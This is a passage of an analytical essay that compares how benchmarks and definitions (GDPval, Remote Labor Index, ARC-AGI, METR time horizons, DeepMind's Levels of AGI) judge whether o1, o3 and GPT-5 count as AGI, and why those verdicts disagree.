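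Brand and Burnham also worry that graders may have rewarded superficial qualities instead of judging as a paying customer would. Some evidence supports this. Claude Opus 4.1 came first largely because of its layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was more accurate. Graders of the same piece of work agreed only 71% of the time, so a difference of a few points between two models doesn't mean much. OpenAI had an interest in a good result, although it published one in which a competitor's model beat its own.

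### What the scores mean under OpenAI's charter

To meet the charter's definition, GPT-5 would have to be "highly autonomous" and outperform people at "most" valuable work. GDPval is the better evidence about "most", because it covers 44 occupations that OpenAI chose for their share of wages. GPT-5 did not meet this standard, since it lost 61% of the comparisons and tied some of the other 39%.

Even a score of 100% would not have shown that GPT-5 could do all the work people are paid to do. The 220 tasks cover about 14% of the job tasks that OpenAI counted in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and none of the manual ones. OpenAI also acknowledged in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) that a job usually involves more than a list of tasks that can be written down.

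GDPval also provides some evidence about autonomy, because Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much time a professional would save by trying the model once, checking the result, and redoing the task by hand if it wasn't good enough:

```
Expected time = M + R + (1 - w) × H
```

Here *M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the time to review its work, *H* is the time a person needs to do the task, and *w* is the model's success rate. For GPT-5, *M* is about 4.5 minutes, *R* is 109 minutes, *H* is 404 minutes and *w* is 0.39. The total time is about 360 minutes, 11% less than doing the task by hand. OpenAI said in its announcement that models can finish these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but most of that advantage disappears when someone has to check the work.

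By the same formula, a model needs a success rate of about 28% before it saves any time. GPT-4o was well below this, o4-mini was barely above it, and o3 cut the expected time by about 7%. The result depends heavily on how good the work has to be. If a company were satisfied with anything usable, GPT-5's success rate would be about 82% and the expected time would fall to a little over three hours. But the formula ignores catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses.

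The Remote Labor Index is a stricter test of "highly autonomous", since nobody helps the agent between the brief and the finished project. Scale AI chose freelance work because it shows most clearly what agents can do on their own. GPT-5 succeeded on only 1.7% of the projects, which suggests it was far from autonomous enough for design and media work. The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and Mazeika and colleagues left out teamwork and anything that requires talking to the client, so the 1.7% is not an estimate of how much remote work GPT-5 could do.

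The two studies therefore agree that GPT-5 was not AGI by the charter's definition, and differ only on how far away it was. Mazeika and colleagues accept that GDPval shows models near human level on specific tasks, but take this as evidence that AI can assist workers rather than complete projects alone. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with very high scores on both tests would mainly change how people work, as they would spend more time planning, delegating and checking.

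Later models improved on GPT-5's GDPval score much faster than on its score for freelance projects. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. It scored only 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on freelance projects. The best result on that index as of July 2026 was 15.8%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

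## What each criterion says about the same model

The best-known verdicts were each about a different model. Altman gave o1 a level, Cowen called o3 AGI, and Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5. The table lists each model against each criterion and leaves a blank where nobody published a result.

| Model | OpenAI's levels | Cowen's impression | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | AGI Score | 50% time horizon | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
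|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Level 2 | | 23.3% (o1-pro) | 0.9% (o1-pro) | | About 40 minutes | | |
| o3 | | AGI | 53% | 2.9% | | About 2 hours | 35.2% | |
| GPT-5 | | | 65.7% | 9.9% | 57% | About 3 hours | 39.0% | 1.7% |

Nine of the table's 24 cells are blank. Four columns have only one entry each ("Level 2", "AGI", 57% and 1.7%), so the table doesn't show whether Hendrycks and colleagues would have scored o3 far below GPT-5, or whether Cowen would have called o1 AGI.

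In the three columns that have a result for every model, o1 comes last and GPT-5 first. GPT-5 also scored higher than o3 on GDPval. But on ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize recorded 75.7% for o3-preview eight months before GPT-5 scored 65.7%, and on PersonQA, o3 invented answers about twice as often as o1.

The order of the three models is also less impressive than it looks, because one company built all three, each to improve on the last. When models from different companies are compared, the ranking depends on the test. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that xAI's Grok 4 solved about 16% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 9.9% for GPT-5. On GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 beat GPT-5.

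GPT-5's percentages range from 1.7% to 65.7%, but 100% means something different on each test. On the AGI Score it means AGI, while on GDPval a model matches the professionals at around 50%, and no score on the ARC puzzles was ever meant to prove AGI. A reader could therefore accept every number in the table and agree that GPT-5 was the best of the three models without knowing how close it was to AGI.

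### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around the blank cells. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of all the possible combinations. They then gave each model one number for its capability and each benchmark one number for its difficulty, much as a chess rating can compare two players who have never met but have played some of the same opponents. The formula is:

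```
Predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(-a × (C - D)))
```

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues choose the values that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Only the differences between capability and difficulty matter, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, at zero.

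They also found that capability predicted METR's time horizons fairly well, accounting for about 85% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons. Their formula for converting one into the other gives the last column below.

| Model | Capability | Share of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Time horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 0% | 4 minutes |
| o1, high effort | 2.28 | 65% | 46 minutes |
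| o3, high effort | 2.51 | 87% | 108 minutes |
| GPT-5, high effort | 2.65 | 100% | 181 minutes |

The order is the same again. For both o3 and GPT-5, the formula gives a horizon between METR's original and revised estimates. This shows that the software tasks and the wider set of benchmarks give a similar picture of these models, but it doesn't independently confirm METR's figures, because Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's own data.

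The scale also helps with Marcus's question about why o3 should have crossed a line that earlier models had not. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so we would expect a gain of about 0.20 between the releases of o1 and o3, and 0.17 between o3 and GPT-5. The actual gains were 0.23 and 0.14. o3 was a slightly larger step than usual, but we can't identify it from these numbers as the point where general intelligence began.

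A single capability score leaves out much about a model whose abilities are uneven. Grok 4 and o3 both score 2.51, so the formula predicts the same result for both on every benchmark. But Grok 4 solved about 16% of ARC-AGI-2, and o3 solved 2.9% at medium effort. GPT-4.5 scores far lower than o3, at 2.09, yet the lawyerly user whom Mowshowitz quoted preferred its analysis of dense documents. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability has more than one dimension. They cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second pattern, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics and is typical of Anthropic's models.

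The method handles missing abilities less well. If every model scores zero on a test of long-term memory, the formula can fit those scores by rating the test as very difficult, without lowering any model's estimated capability. Hendrycks and colleagues would take the same zeros as evidence that all the models lack something people have. Ho and colleagues also warn that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where GPT-5 was strongest.

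The scale supports the order of the three models, but it can't show how close any of them is to AGI because no point on it represents a human.

### Exchanging the criteria

GPT-5 would almost certainly have passed Cowen's test, since it did better than o3 on every test in the table that both took. The main risk would have been the router sending his question about Burliuk's paintings to the fast model.

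It is harder to find a model that clearly fails Cowen's test, because he never explained what an answer would have to lack for him to withhold the AGI label. His standard was higher than that of the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that GPT-4 and its rivals were already AGI because they could discuss so many topics and do so many kinds of task. By their standard, o1, o3 and GPT-5 would all qualify.

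o1, o3 and GPT-5 all fail Chollet's criterion, since ordinary people solved many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that all three models got wrong. Every leading model also failed it in March 2026, when none could score 1% on the new ARC-AGI-3 games. The verdict has since become less clear, because EconoTimes (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one set-up and 99.9% with another. Only the lower score leaves much room to claim that the games are still hard for AI, and Chollet never specified how low a score has to be for a task to count as "hard".

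Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI would remove only one reason to deny that a model is AGI. Faisal reports that a contest entry from Tufa Labs, which can run without an internet connection, scored 72.56% on private ARC-AGI-3 games. A system built for a puzzle contest can evidently do well on these games without being able to do most other things.

If OpenAI's level 2 required a model to solve unfamiliar puzzles as well as people do, o1-pro would not have reached it, because it scored far below people on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Neither would o3 or GPT-5. By this stricter standard, AI reached level 2 between December 2025, when a system built around GPT-5.2 beat the average participant's score on ARC-AGI-2, and July 2026, when ARC Prize recorded over 90% for Claude Opus 5 on both sets. That is 15 to 22 months after Altman first placed o1 at the beginning of level 2.

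Altman's claim holds only if "basic problem-solving", the phrase used for level 2, includes science and mathematics problems but excludes the grid puzzles. He could reply that level 2 never mentioned unfamiliar problems, but a puzzle that people solve without training is surely more basic than a doctorate-level chemistry question.

The AGI Score would have put o1 and o3 short of general intelligence too. Neither model's parameters changed as people used it, so both would presumably have scored zero for memory storage, which would have limited their totals to 90%. Like GPT-5, o3 doesn't meet the standard in OpenAI's charter, because it lost an even larger share of its comparisons with professionals than GPT-5 did.

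*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly checks a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks, against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim could hold under definitions based on performance at selected tasks, but not under those based on a full psychological profile or on learning efficiency. The paper leaves economic definitions undecided for lack of evidence that AI could replace workers. That is too cautious for GPT-5, because GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both suggest that the model did not outperform people at most paid work.

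### GPT-5 and the Levels of AGI

All these criteria draw a line, or at least name an end point. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed several lines instead. Their Levels of AGI, the Google DeepMind scale, compare a system with people on a wide range of mental tasks:

1. Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
2. Competent: at least as good as the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
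3. Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
4. Exceptional, originally called "virtuoso": at least the 99th percentile.
5. Superhuman: better than everyone.

From level 2 up, "skilled adults" means only people who have the skill in question. A model's English writing, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This is much stricter than Kazemi's "better than most humans at most tasks", since a model gets no credit for beating people who never learned the skill.

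Morris and colleagues put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI at level 1 on the scale and the charter's at level 4, and they think level 2 fits many other definitions best. So two people could agree that a model is at level 2 and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

To reach a level, a system has to meet that level's standard on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues decline to give a percentage. They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They also leave open which tasks belong on the list and whether any, such as learning a new skill, should be required.

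Whether GPT-5 mastered most of the ten domains depends on the score required for mastery and on what "most" means. The domain scores are not percentiles, but if mastery requires seven of the ten points in a domain, GPT-5 mastered four domains. If four points are enough, it mastered eight, which is most of them in ordinary English but possibly not the "very high" share that Morris and colleagues have in mind.

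The rule is easier to apply to individual tasks. o1 beat 89% of competitors in simulated Codeforces contests, so it was competent at competitive programming and just short of expert. It also did at least as well as people with doctorates on GPQA Diamond. GDPval offers a rough check for GPT-5. A model at the median of a profession would match or beat a randomly chosen member about half the time, and GPT-5 did so 39% of the time. But OpenAI had picked unusually experienced professionals, so GPT-5 may have been closer to the median of everyone who does such work. It was far below the median on freelance design and video projects.

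Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of 2023 at level 1 but have not placed o1, o3 or GPT-5. When they revised their paper in September 2025, a month after GPT-5 came out, they still listed level 2 as "not yet achieved", but the text they kept describes systems as of September 2023. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel interpret the scheme as putting systems from around 2024 at level 1, which would include o1. In an overview of AGI definitions, METR also reports level 1 for ChatGPT and Gemini, without specifying which models.

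*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that now covers later models, comes closest to a published placement of these models, though it uses a different scale. It lists o1 as an advanced language model, one step below "partial" AGI. It lists o3 as "possibly" partial AGI, but only with tools and supporting software, and mainly for mathematics, programming and some hard sciences.

If "most" means something like 90% of tasks, all three models probably belong at Level 1. That would put GPT-5 on the same level as the ChatGPT of 2023, although GPT-5 was far more capable. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a related objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that Morris and colleagues treat every system as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five degrees of generality instead, but one of these requires a system to work across "the majority" of human cognitive domains, which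 raises the same difficulty as "most".

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) avoids the word "most". It divides cognition into ten faculties and proposes to report the percentage of people a system outperforms in each. One of its milestones is to beat the median person in all ten. Requiring all ten is stricter than requiring "most", but the people are easier to beat, because the comparison group is a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, whatever their skills. GPT-5 lost seven points on the AGI Score for response speed, which is not one of the ten faculties.

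GPT-5 would probably still miss that milestone, since both learning and memory are on the list. However, Burnell and colleagues use only hypothetical systems as examples, and they think there are too few good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition to assess real systems reliably.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Some of the verdicts conflicted because they referred to different versions of a model. The 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 that people cited for o3 in early 2025 was o3-preview's score, while the 53% cited that summer was the score of the model OpenAI had released. More testing can settle disputes like this, as long as testers report the version, the effort setting and the software around the model. Differences in that software explain GPT-6 Astra's two scores. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system that people use, including its built-in tools, although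 they admit this is a bit like deciding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Outsiders can't run more tests on o3-preview because OpenAI never released it.

Judges also measured different things, so GPT-5's 39% on GDPval and its 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index can both be right. More testing could explain the gap. For example, researchers could give GPT-5 freelance projects that consist only of documents and spreadsheets to see how much of its failure came from design and video. Tests could also fill some of the blank cells, starting with an AGI Score for o3.

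A third source of conflict is the rule for combining results. GPT-5's ten scores give a total of 58% with the ordinary average and 24% with the measure Fourati prefers, which penalizes weak abilities heavily. Running the tests again would not tell us which rule to use. If Fourati's totals predicted success at real jobs better than the average did, that would be a good reason to prefer his measure, but nobody can check this with totals for only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

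Finally, people mean different things by AGI. Cowen and Marcus agreed that o3 failed some easy questions but disagreed about whether an AGI could fail them, which no test can decide. People can also use the same phrase differently. Someone who says that a model outperforms "a well-educated adult" may mean on many tasks, while Hendrycks and colleagues mean across all ten domains. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats the choice of definition as a question of authority, and asks who wrote each definition, who profits from it and who may change it. This makes sense when money or law depends on the word, as it did for Microsoft's licences, but in other cases people can just say which definition they are using.

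Better models could make the last two disagreements matter less without resolving them. If a model had full marks in all ten domains, every rule for combining the scores would give 100%, and Marcus would have far fewer failures on easy tasks to point to. The choice of rule and definition mattered so much in 2025 because the models were much better at some tasks than others.

### Where Altman and the psychologists' test agree

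Altman defined AGI differently from Hendrycks and colleagues, but they identified the same gap in GPT-5. Altman's main reason for not calling the model AGI was its lack of continual learning, which matches the zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave it for memory storage. They agreed even though Altman had good reason to praise a product he was launching and Hendrycks's colleagues included Marcus, one of OpenAI's most persistent critics.

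The two judgments were not entirely independent, because everyone in the field knew that the parameters of such models stay fixed after training, and Hendrycks and colleagues may well have read Altman's remarks. They also tested something narrower than learning on the job. The agreement is still significant, because both could have treated the gap as a minor limitation of a very capable system.

Learning is also central to Chollet's definition of intelligence, and Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality. Cowen's test is the clear exception because he asked o3 about things it had already learned. Its inability to learn anything lasting from him therefore could not affect his verdict.
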